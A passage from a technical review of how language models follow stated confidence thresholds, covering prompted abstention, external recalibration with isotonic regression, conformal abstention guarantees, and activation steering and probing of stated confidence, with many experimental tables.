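When Moon removed the question and answer and posed the same problem in the abstract, the average rose to 0.18, and Tulu 3's checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. These models can apparently compare two numbers to some extent, but do it less well when the prompt includes an actual question and answer. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also gave about as much weight to their own P(True) as to the supplied probability, so their low scores could partly reflect disagreement with the number in the prompt.

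Two larger models, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and Phi-4, did better when Moon supplied the probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers with the "I abstain" line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Being able to apply a threshold to a supplied probability wasn't enough to make them apply it to their own confidence.

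### Rewards, penalties and stated confidence

Other experiments have found weak or uneven responses to stated payoffs. In *I-CALM*, discussed in the previous section, Zong and colleagues varied both the reward for abstaining and the penalty for errors. Moon reports that changing the reward affected abstention much more than changing the penalty did. Expected scores can't generally explain this difference, because changing either one can produce the same confidence threshold.

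This seems to conflict with Moon's own result, because raising t, the reward for abstaining in Moon's wording, had almost no effect. Moon suggests that whether the prompt offers any reward for abstaining matters much more than the size of the reward. If so, a stated payoff works more as a hint that abstaining is acceptable than as a number in a calculation.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) used a test called RiskEval to compare models' decisions about whether to answer with their stated confidence under different penalties. In Moon's summary, the models abstained at nearly the same rate when the penalty changed, but applying a cut-off to their stated confidence afterwards improved the score. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models didn't use in their decisions.

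Breaking the task into steps may help. Moon also describes *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), in which leading models refused more as the penalty grew but still fell short of the best possible decisions. They made better decisions when they answered the question, estimated their confidence and worked out the expected score in separate steps.

### Training a model to follow thresholds

Training might make a model follow a threshold when a prompt can't. Moon trained OLMo 3 on 2,276 trivia questions, using examples that showed when to answer and when to abstain. For each question, Moon used labelled answers to convert P(True) into an estimated chance of being right. The example gave the answer if this estimate was above the stated threshold and "I don't know" if it wasn't. The training prompts stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, gave no rule, or forbade abstaining.

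The trained model didn't learn a general rule. It answered 31% of questions at the familiar threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at the unfamiliar, more lenient threshold of 0.3. At 0.75 it answered about 1% and scored no better than a model that always abstained. Its caution was also fragile, since asking it to keep the reply to a few words raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to more than 92%.

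Moon then trained another version with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. This one answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, including at thresholds it hadn't seen:

| Stated threshold | 0.3 | 0.4 (unseen) | 0.5 | 0.6 (unseen) | 0.75 (unseen) | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on two thresholds | 17% (unseen) | not tested | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained on four thresholds | 64% | 54% | 27% | 19% | 5% | 0% |

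The version trained on more than two thresholds broke the consistency pattern on only 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the version trained on two. But at unseen thresholds, its decisions matched the correct training rule no better than the rule for a neighbouring threshold. The request for short replies also made it answer 93% of questions at t = 0.75. Moon trained this version once and used 50% more examples, so the improvement may not come from the extra thresholds alone.

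Training worked better on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Training on only two thresholds raised its score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088, though this result also comes from a single run.

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to state better calibrated confidence, so that a threshold could be applied to it. Two of the three trained versions gave 29% for nearly every answer. This brought their average confidence closer to their accuracy, but the number was useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

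### Why the results differ

Model size doesn't seem to explain the gap between Moon's results and those of Kumaran and colleagues, who used models with at least 27 billion parameters. Gemma responded strongly with the right prompt, while Moon's two larger models with 32 billion parameters barely responded. Across the eight additional models Moon tested, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 with the "I abstain" line changed abstention by −0.6 to +4.8 points.

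General ability may still matter. The leading models in the *Nature* study abstained more at higher thresholds, with the same wording and similar questions. When Moon tested the fully trained version of each of the four small families on a related set of questions, none abstained measurably more at t = 0.9 than at 0.75. A version of OLMo 3 that reasons before answering didn't clearly do better. Its abstention rate rose from 35% to 38%, but Moon tested it on only 100 questions, so the true change could be anything from a small fall to a rise of 12 percentage points.

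The task format also differed. Kumaran and colleagues made abstaining one of five numbered replies, and their prompt set out the steps of choosing an answer, rating it and comparing the rating with the threshold. Moon's prompt stated the rule and left those steps to the model. Given the results of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, spelling out the steps could account for part of the difference. Offering advice from an all-knowing model may also have made abstaining more attractive, which would help explain why GPT-4o abstained so often.

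Prompt selection certainly contributed in Gemma's case. With the original prompt, Gemma's abstention had no significant relationship with the threshold, much like that of Moon's models. Moon tried several wordings at t = 0.75, which produced abstention rates from 9% to 55%, but varied the threshold only with the original rule and the version with the "I abstain" line. Another wording might have made the small models respond to the threshold. However, searching for one and reporting only the best result would overstate how well stated thresholds usually work.

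A ceiling effect can explain only some of these results. With the extra line, Moon's models already abstained on 93% of questions at t = 0.5, which left little room for an increase. In the formula for GPT-4o, raising the threshold by 40 points multiplies the odds of abstaining by about 3.7, which would raise a rate of 93% only to 98%. But when Moon used the rule alone, the same multiplier would have raised abstention from 24% to about 54%, and it fell to 19%. In Phi-4 with the line, abstention would have risen from 38% to about 69%, and the actual figure was 41%. These estimates are rough because questions differ in difficulty, but the last two gaps are too large for a ceiling to explain.

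To separate the effects of model and prompt, researchers would need to run Kumaran and colleagues' prompt on Moon's models and Moon's prompts on GPT-4o. Until then, an operator should test the number in a prompt on each model. Running the same questions at several thresholds shows whether, and how far, coverage falls as the threshold rises. The number that gives the desired behaviour may be quite different from the intended threshold. For example, to get an even chance of an answer from GPT-4o at 80% confidence on these multiple-choice questions, an operator would have to write 46% in the prompt.

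## Confidence thresholds applied outside the model

An operator who doesn't trust a model to follow a confidence threshold can have separate software apply it. The model answers every question, and the software estimates the chance that each answer is right. If the estimate exceeds the threshold t, the software shows the user the answer. Otherwise it shows "I don't know". The model doesn't need to be given the threshold, so raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't change its answers or its own confidence.

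### From a score to a decision

Moon built such a system from P(True). The prompt forbids the model from abstaining, so every question gets an answer. In a new conversation, the model then receives the question with its proposed answer and is asked for a letter meaning "true" or "false". The software records the probabilities of the two letters, repeats the question with the options reversed, and averages the results to cancel out any preference for one letter.

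P(True) is often too high, so the software has to convert it into a realistic chance of being right. Moon did this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. It needs answers that someone has already marked. The software sorts them by score and gives each a value of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two and replaces them with their average. It repeats this, weighting each group by its size, until the values never fall. Here is an example with eight answers:

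| P(True) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |
| Recalibrated probability | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

At t = 0.75, a cut-off on the raw scores would release five answers, two of them wrong. After recalibration, it would release only the last answer. The 0 and the 1 at the ends are each based on a single answer, which is far too little evidence. In one experiment, Moon required at least 30 answers in every group.

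In this system, coverage can't rise as the threshold t rises. Each answer's probability is fixed before the software compares it with t, so an answer that fails at 0.5 also fails at 0.75. Moon's prompted models often broke this pattern.

Coverage would still fall as t rose if the software assigned the probabilities at random, but the released answers would be no more accurate than the withheld ones. At t = 0.9, where the penalty for an error is 9 points, a model that is right half the time would then lose an average of 4 points per released answer.

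The threshold also doesn't change the wording of the answers it lets through. At t = 0.5, an answer with a 55% chance of being right can sound as certain as one with a 95% chance, unless the software also displays the number.

### Chow's rule and the risk–coverage curve

The theory behind such thresholds goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of classifiers that can reject a case. Rejecting carries a fixed penalty c, an error carries a penalty of 1, and a right answer carries none. If the probabilities are correct, the best rule is to reject whenever the probability p of being right is below 1 − c. This is the break-even rule from the previous section, with t = 1 − c. If the penalty for rejecting is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8.

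Recalibration only has to put each answer's probability on the correct side of the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a threshold of 0.8 leads to the same decision whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

Research on selective classification, in which a classifier may abstain, compares systems by their coverage and their selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers they give. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) describes the risk–coverage curve as a standard way to show how one changes with the other. To draw it, an analyst releases the answers one at a time, starting with the most confident, and records the error rate at each step. The eight answers above give this curve:

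| Answers released | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 43% | 50% |

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that the area under the curve is the average of these error rates. The average here is 36%, compared with 50% for a random order and 18% for a perfect one. Changing t moves the system along the curve, and recalibration changes which point a given t selects. Lowering the curve requires a score that ranks the answers better.

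A stricter cut-off can also make the error rate worse. In this example, going from four released answers to two doubles it.

### How it compares with prompting

Moon compared the external threshold with the previous section's "I abstain" prompt, which also stated the threshold. Moon tested both policies on the same 500 questions, and the table gives averages over the 12 small open checkpoints. Under the reward form of the scoring rule, the gain over always abstaining is coverage × (accuracy − t).

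| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, prompt | 7% | 9% | 8% |
| Questions answered, external threshold | 46% | 17% | 4% |
| Accuracy of those answers, prompt | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| Accuracy of those answers, external threshold | 71% | 82% | 89% |
| Gain over always abstaining, prompt | 0.025 | 0.008 | −0.005 |
| Gain over always abstaining, external threshold | 0.092 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
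| Gain from releasing exactly the right answers | 0.237 | 0.119 | 0.047 |

At t = 0.5, the external threshold clearly did better for all 12 checkpoints. At 0.75, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. At 0.9, it was just large enough, but regrading about three replies per checkpoint would erase it.

The advantage at a threshold of 0.5 probably came from answering more questions. When Moon kept only the answers with the highest P(True), matching the number the prompted model had given, they were 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than the prompted model's answers, a difference that could also be due to chance. So the prompted models chose reasonably well which questions to answer, but they answered far too few for a threshold of 0.5.

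The last row shows how much a better score could add. The external threshold achieved 39% of the possible gain at t = 0.5, 10% at 0.75 and 2% at 0.9. As the threshold rises, the system has to find a small group of answers that are almost all correct, and P(True) doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones well enough for that.

### The labels matter as much as the score

The comparison favoured the external threshold in one respect, because the labels used for recalibration came from the same 500 questions used for testing. Moon split the questions into five parts and recalibrated each part with labels from the other four. No answer's label affected its own probability, but the labelled questions were of exactly the same kind as the test questions.

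In a separate experiment with OLMo 3, Moon varied the number of labels (marked answers) at t = 0.75. On the penalty scale, where always abstaining scores 0 and an error loses 3 points, the system scored −0.042 with 100 labels, 0.023 with 200 and 0.036 with all 2,540. Most of the benefit came from the first 200 labels. At t = 0.9, the system scored slightly below always abstaining, even with all the labels.

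A threshold on raw P(True), set without any labels, scored −0.887, as bad as answering every question and getting 53% right. P(True) ranked this model's answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81, so the problem was where the threshold was set.

Labels from a different kind of question can also put the threshold in the wrong place. Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects. At t = 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and earned a reward 0.066 below that of always abstaining, which implies that about half of its answers were right. The "I abstain" prompt, which needs no labels, scored 0.071 higher than the recalibrated system.

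In the opposite direction, with labels from PopQA, the system was too cautious on TriviaQA. At t = 0.75, it answered only 11% of the questions and did about as well as the prompt. At t = 0.5, it still beat the prompt by 0.104.

The isotonic curve never falls, so applying it to a new set of questions doesn't reorder the answers, but the same cut-off can correspond to a different accuracy. Suppose answers with a P(True) of 0.95 are right 80% of the time on ordinary trivia and 50% of the time on obscure subjects. A curve fitted on the trivia maps 0.95 to 0.80, so a threshold of t = 0.75 releases these answers in both cases.

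More elaborate scores have the same weakness. Radharapu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its verdict is right. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the probe had an ECE of 0.059 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.107 for stated confidence. On RewardBench, an easier set of judgments, the probe's confidence was too low, and its ECE was 0.106, compared with 0.027 for stated confidence. The probe was not trained on either set.

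### Conformal abstention

A cut-off that works well on labelled questions may do so partly by luck. As *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes, classical methods for choosing a cut-off generally don't guarantee the error rate among the answers a system gives. Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a cut-off with a guarantee that holds for any confidence score, though a poor score makes the system abstain more often.

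Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, sampled several answers to each question and had the model judge which of them matched. The system abstained when its best-supported answer had too few matches. To set the cut-off, they chose the lowest one that satisfied

(wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled questions and α is the error limit. With 199 labelled questions and a limit of 10%, the system could release at most 19 wrong answers. The added 1 covers the possibility that it also gets the next question wrong.

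The guarantee is that, on average, the system will answer no more than a share α of all questions wrongly. It does not limit the error rate among the questions the system chooses to answer. A system that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong still meets a 10% limit, and a system that always abstains meets any limit.

Users would rather know the error rate among the answers they see, but that is harder to guarantee because, as in the eight-answer example, it can rise when the cut-off becomes stricter. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calculates a pessimistic estimate of that error rate for each cut-off, then selects the most permissive cut-off whose estimate stays within the limit. Suppose a cut-off releases 100 labelled answers and the operator wants 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 10%. The answers can then contain at most four errors, because five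 would be compatible with a true rate of 10.2%.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives guarantees for how often a system answers instead of abstaining and how often those answers are right. Its confidence score accounts for how strongly the model's stored knowledge changed the model's internal activations. On average across six sets of questions, 75.0% of the released answers were right, a higher share than with any other method tested.

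### How much a guarantee costs

The minimum amount of abstention follows from simple arithmetic. The most efficient system would withhold only wrong answers. If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the system withholds a share a, all of them wrong, the remaining error rate is (μ − a) / (1 − a). Keeping that at or below α requires

a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, used this formula to check which target error rates were realistic. A model with a 24% error rate has to abstain on at least 15.6% of cases to reach a 10% error rate on the rest. On NQ Open, a hard set of factual questions where the models averaged 80% errors, the minimum was 78%. Real systems have to abstain more, because they also withhold some right answers.

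Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets covering question answering, text classification and information extraction. With error targets of 20% or less, the best method could certify a confidence cut-off in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. All 80 cut-offs kept the error rate within the target on new data of the same kind. When Kotte repeated the experiment with five random splits of the data, one of 409 certified cut-offs exceeded its target.

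Sampling consistency was the best score on seven of the eight datasets. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.62 for the better of two scores based on token probabilities. Combining several scores usually improved the ranking slightly, but it never produced a certificate when every individual score had failed to.

### When the questions change

All of these guarantees assume that the labelled questions and the new ones are exchangeable, as if drawn from one shuffled pile. The next question is then equally likely to fall anywhere among the labelled ones, so the errors on those indicate what to expect. If users start asking about a different subject, the labelled questions stop representing the new ones and the guarantees no longer hold. The software's output doesn't show this, because the system keeps answering and abstaining as before.

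Kotte set cut-offs on one dataset and used them on another, for example from TriviaQA to NQ Open. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 such transfers. The other two met the target only by abstaining on nearly every question. When Kotte adjusted the cut-off after each answer, 14 of the 16 still missed the target at every adjustment speed tried.

A different monitor stayed within the target in all 16 transfers and released 65% to 97% of answers where the target was achievable. But it needed the correct result even for questions on which it abstained. Few deployed systems get that much feedback, since someone has to check answers that users never see.

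*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes a method that sets a confidence cut-off using only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of the answers it releases. If an answer scores 0.8, every cut-off up to 0.8 would have released it, so the method uses that one rating to evaluate all of them. It does not assume that future questions will resemble past ones.

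It guarantees the target error rate only over the long run. The number of errors beyond the target can grow with the square root of the number of questions, so quadrupling the questions halves the possible excess per question. Kotte proved that if the questions can change arbitrarily, a system that gets feedback only on the answers it releases cannot be guaranteed to stay within its target at every moment, unless it never answers. An operator who relies on users' ratings therefore has to accept extra errors after the questions change, while the cut-off adjusts.

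## Activation steering of stated confidence

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations, which can change how sure the model says it is without changing the prompt or the weights. An external threshold can withhold an answer but can't change the model's stated confidence. Steering requires access to the activations, so it is mostly limited to models with published weights.

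### How to build a steering vector

To build a steering vector for confidence, researchers run the model on many questions, record the activations at one layer (several thousand numbers for each token), and sort the runs by the confidence the model stated. They then average the activations in each group and subtract:

v = mean(h in high-confidence runs) − mean(h in low-confidence runs)

Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out, leaving their difference in v. While the model generates its reply, software replaces h, the activation at the chosen layer and token, with h + αv. A positive α pushes the model towards its high-confidence state, and a negative α pushes it towards its low-confidence state.

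Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) in high-confidence runs and (1, 2) in low-confidence runs. Then v is (2, −1), and steering with α = 0.5 turns an activation of (2, 2) into (3, 1.5).

The vector v may represent more than confidence. For example, if the high-confidence questions were also shorter, v would partly encode length. Comparing runs on the same question reduces this problem. Researchers usually choose the layer and α by trying several combinations on a separate set of questions.

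### Where a model stores its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used steering to test whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for a rating, or does so while answering and stores the result. They mainly tested Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break, a request for one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon, after which Gemma gave its rating.

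A model processes each token using only the text before it. The request for a rating comes after the line break, so any confidence signal at the line break must have formed without that request.

The researchers built their vector from 25 runs rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", all with correct answers. They scaled it to 3% of the activation's length, multiplied it by 2 or 5, and added it at one token and one layer at a time. Steering at the line break moved the rating up or down, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon also moved the rating, but most strongly at layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that Gemma stores its confidence just after the answer and retrieves it when it gives a rating.

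Steering had no effect on stated confidence at several control positions: the token right after the line break, an earlier colon in the rating instructions, the first token of the answer, and the colon before the answer. General disruption can't explain why steering worked at the line break but not at the next token, because the vector disturbed the activations about as much at both.

Steering at the colon before the answer is an especially useful control because the activations there produce the probabilities for the answer's first token. It did not change stated confidence, which suggests that stated confidence is not a simple readout of token confidence. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained another 38%.

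Kumaran and colleagues also copied the line-break activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. In another test, they replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, and high ratings fell to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the original activation at the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none.

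The recovery was only partial, so the line break is probably not the only route for the information. In Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, the information was also spread through the reasoning, especially near the end.

Other self-reports may work differently. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered numerical self-ratings in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering only before the rating question barely changed the ratings, except for ratings of focus. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the effect of steering throughout.

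### Eleven prompts and one direction

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) measured how far steering can move stated confidence. They tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions from MATH (competition problems), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

The model received each question under 11 framings, designed to produce both high and low ratings for the same question. One framing described the model as extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, another described it as a capable problem solver, a third requested a rating that matched its real chance of success, and a fourth added nothing to the basic prompt. In every case, the model had to rate its chance of solving the problem without solving it.

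For each question, Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activation for confidence ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%. They averaged these differences over all questions to get a vector. Difficulty and topic cancel out because both averages are for the same question. Framing can't cancel out because the high and low ratings for a question come from different framings, although Miao and Ungar say it does. The vector may therefore partly encode the effect of being told to be cautious.

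The researchers rescaled the vector to the average length of an activation and added it at every token of the reply. These are some of the resulting averages of stated confidence, in percent:

| Model and questions | α = −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MATH | 23.1 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 88.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama, MATH | 18.2 | 29.3 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 71.4 | 85.8 |
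| Qwen, MATH | 29.3 | 35.7 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 92.5 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 52.6 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |

Mistral's average stated confidence rose from 23% to 99% on the same mathematics problems. It stayed the same between α = 0 and 0.25, then jumped by 24 points. Qwen's moved by less than 12 points on TruthfulQA over the whole range of α. At α = 0.75, the added vector is 75% of the length of a typical activation, compared with at most 15% in Kumaran and colleagues' main experiments.

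A vector built only from MATH also worked on the other questions, moving Llama's average on TriviaQA from 6.0% at α = −0.75 to 76.5% at 0.75. However, the average without steering was 24.2% in this experiment and 48.1% in the first one. The two should match, because α = 0 adds nothing, so something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt or the choice of questions. The results of the two experiments therefore aren't directly comparable.

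Vectors from base models also steered the instruction-tuned versions. The tuned Llama model's average stated confidence was 87.8% without steering, 11.4% at α = −0.75 and 95.8% at α = 0.75.

### The directions for confidence and accuracy

Miao and Ungar then looked for a second direction, one that tracks accuracy. They asked the models each question 50 times, with a prompt that didn't mention confidence, and recorded how often the answer was right. They trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the Qwen base model, the probe's output correlated with measured accuracy at 0.80. They trained another probe to predict stated confidence.

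Each probe has a direction a, the list of weights it gives to the numbers in the activation. Cosine similarity compares two directions:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the probes for accuracy and stated confidence stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

To see what this means for steering, suppose the model's rating is roughly a weighted sum of its activation, w · h + b. Adding αv changes the rating to

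w · h + b + α(w · v)

The last term doesn't depend on the question, so if it equals 15 points, a rating of 40% becomes 55% and 80% becomes 95%, whether the answers are right or wrong. Any fixed vector would have this effect. Because the confidence and accuracy directions are nearly orthogonal, steering along the confidence direction also barely changes the internal accuracy estimate, so the model can state 95% while its activations still predict a wrong answer.

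Confidence ratings can't go above 100%, so steering strongly toward higher confidence also brings them closer together. When the average rating is 99%, there is little room for right answers to get higher ratings than wrong ones.

A low cosine between two probes is weak evidence by itself. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Two probes can also make the same predictions while pointing in different directions. For example, if two numbers in the activation always rise and fall together, one probe could use the first and the other the second, and their predictions would match perfectly even though their cosine was 0.

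Miao and Ungar tested how separate the signals for accuracy and stated confidence were. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they instead removed the ten best directions for stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. The strongest correlation between combinations of the two groups of directions was 0.40. The signals were therefore mostly, but not entirely, separate in this model.

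### Solving and rating in one pass

The relationship between the directions for stated confidence and accuracy also depends on the prompt. In a further test, Miao and Ungar built both directions by subtracting average activations, as for a steering vector. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine between the directions reached +0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so high stated confidence went with activations typical of low accuracy.

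They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of a hard problem for a sign that it is doing well. But their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations before the reply began, so no reasoning had taken place yet. The instruction to do both tasks must have caused the change, which makes the effort explanation doubtful. The +0.26 also shows that whether the directions are "nearly orthogonal" depends on how researchers define them.

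When the researchers steered a reply containing both the solution and the confidence rating, accuracy fell more the further they pushed stated confidence, probably because they were also altering the activations that produced the solution. Steering can also change the course of reasoning. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), lowering confidence made a Qwen3 model reopen a question it was about to answer. An operator who only wants a different confidence rating should ask for it in a separate pass and steer only that pass.

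### Choosing a different push for each question

Steering by a fixed amount can't correct a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, so Miao and Ungar developed a two-stage method.

First, the accuracy probe reads the activations at the end of the question, and isotonic regression corrects its output to give the confidence the model should state. Second, the software looks up the α that produces this confidence on average. The researchers measured this relationship by testing α values from −2 to 2 on separate questions.

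The figures for Mistral on MATH illustrate the second stage. If the probe predicts a 30% chance of success, the target lies between the averages for α = −0.75 and −0.50, and a straight line between them gives α ≈ −0.69. A prediction of 90% gives α ≈ 0.53. The paper fits a smooth curve instead of straight lines. The model then rates its confidence with that steering applied, in a separate pass from the one that solves the problem.

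The table shows ECE on MATH in percentage points. It compares the method with unsteered ratings and with *SteerConf*, which combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts.

| Model | Unsteered | *SteerConf* | Two-stage steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

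Steering reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by factors of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4, although the paper describes the improvement as four- to sevenfold. The test was favourable in one respect, because the researchers averaged 50 steered ratings for each question and compared the result with accuracy over 50 attempts. A user who sees only one rating would get a noisier number.

### How much of the gain comes from the probe

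The second stage is meant to make the model state a number the software already has, which is the probe's prediction. If it worked perfectly, the stated confidence would equal that prediction, including its mistakes. All the information about which questions to raise or lower confidence on comes from the probe, so the software could simply print the prediction next to the answer. Miao and Ungar didn't report the probe's own ECE in this comparison, so their results don't show whether steering preserved the probe's accuracy.

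They also did not report how well the best single α would have done, which matters because a fixed push can greatly reduce ECE. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes steering two 3-billion-parameter models. The researchers took wrong answers in which the models had stated high confidence and replaced each with the right answer. They kept the cases where this lowered stated confidence and used the difference in activations as their vector. They then subtracted α times this vector at the ten parts of the network that contributed most to the high stated confidence.

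These are their results for the Llama model on PopQA:

| α | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.570 | 0.338 | 0.196 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| Brier score | 0.495 | 0.287 | 0.189 | 0.146 | 0.161 | 0.163 |

At α = 0.6, ECE was almost 0, although the steering used no estimate of which answers were right. But a model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence would get very similar scores, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. The Brier score was best at α = 0.5, where ECE was three times as high. The stronger steering may have improved the average stated confidence while erasing useful differences between answers. On MMLU, the best settings reduced ECE by only 33% in the Qwen model and 57% in the Llama model.

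Zhao and colleagues also found that the parts of the network that inflate confidence respond to the answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is correct. This is consistent with confidence and accuracy having separate directions, and it explains why turning these parts down lowers confidence in general.

An earlier experiment with adaptive steering separated the choice of questions from the choice of direction. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, built a vector from questions that models answered with hedges and questions they answered assertively. They set the push for each question to

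α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty

with a minimum of 0 and a fixed maximum. Semantic uncertainty measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers, and verbal uncertainty measures how much the wording hedges. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, α is 0.6, and the model hedges more. If they are 0.2 and 0.8, α is 0, so the method never makes a model sound surer.

In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, activation steering reduced the share of questions with a confident wrong answer from 32.4% to 22.3%, on average over three sets of questions. Right answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Hedging increased mainly on wrong answers, where average verbal uncertainty rose from 0.49 to 0.61, compared with a rise from 0.17 to 0.20 on right answers.

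Ji and colleagues then replaced their vector with random ones and applied these to the same questions at the same strength. The table shows the percentage of questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly.

| Questions | No steering | Random vector | Hedging vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 |
| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 21.6 |

On TriviaQA, random vectors produced about three quarters of the improvement, so most of it came from choosing the right questions to steer. They produced less than half on the other two datasets, where the vector's direction mattered more.

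### Probes of forecasting models

An operator can also use a probe without steering the model. Sarfati and colleagues' forecaster stated about the same confidence at different temperatures. They trained probes on its activations to predict whether each forecast would be right, and did the same with two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
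|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The specialised forecaster's stated confidence ranked forecasts as well as the probe did, but it was too high at the upper end. Forecasts with a stated probability of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. A curve fitted to past results could correct most of this overconfidence without access to the activations.

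The GLM probes had a higher AUROC and a lower ECE. Some of this advantage may have come from runs in which the reasoning already revealed the final answer or probability. Without those runs, the AUROC advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the GLM-4.7-Flash advantage could be due to chance.

The ECE comparison favours the probes because they learned from labelled outcomes, while the stated probabilities were not corrected. In a fairer test on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model to state calibrated confidence, then corrected its stated confidence with isotonic regression. The corrected values had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

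### Evidence that confidence and accuracy overlap

The forecaster's results are hard to reconcile with a complete separation between stated confidence and internal signals of accuracy. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with about 0.5 if it contained no information about accuracy. When Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from the prompt or inserted misleading ones, the probe's estimate and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. Unrelated signals would agree about half the time. Gemma's ratings in the storage experiments also contained information about accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.71.

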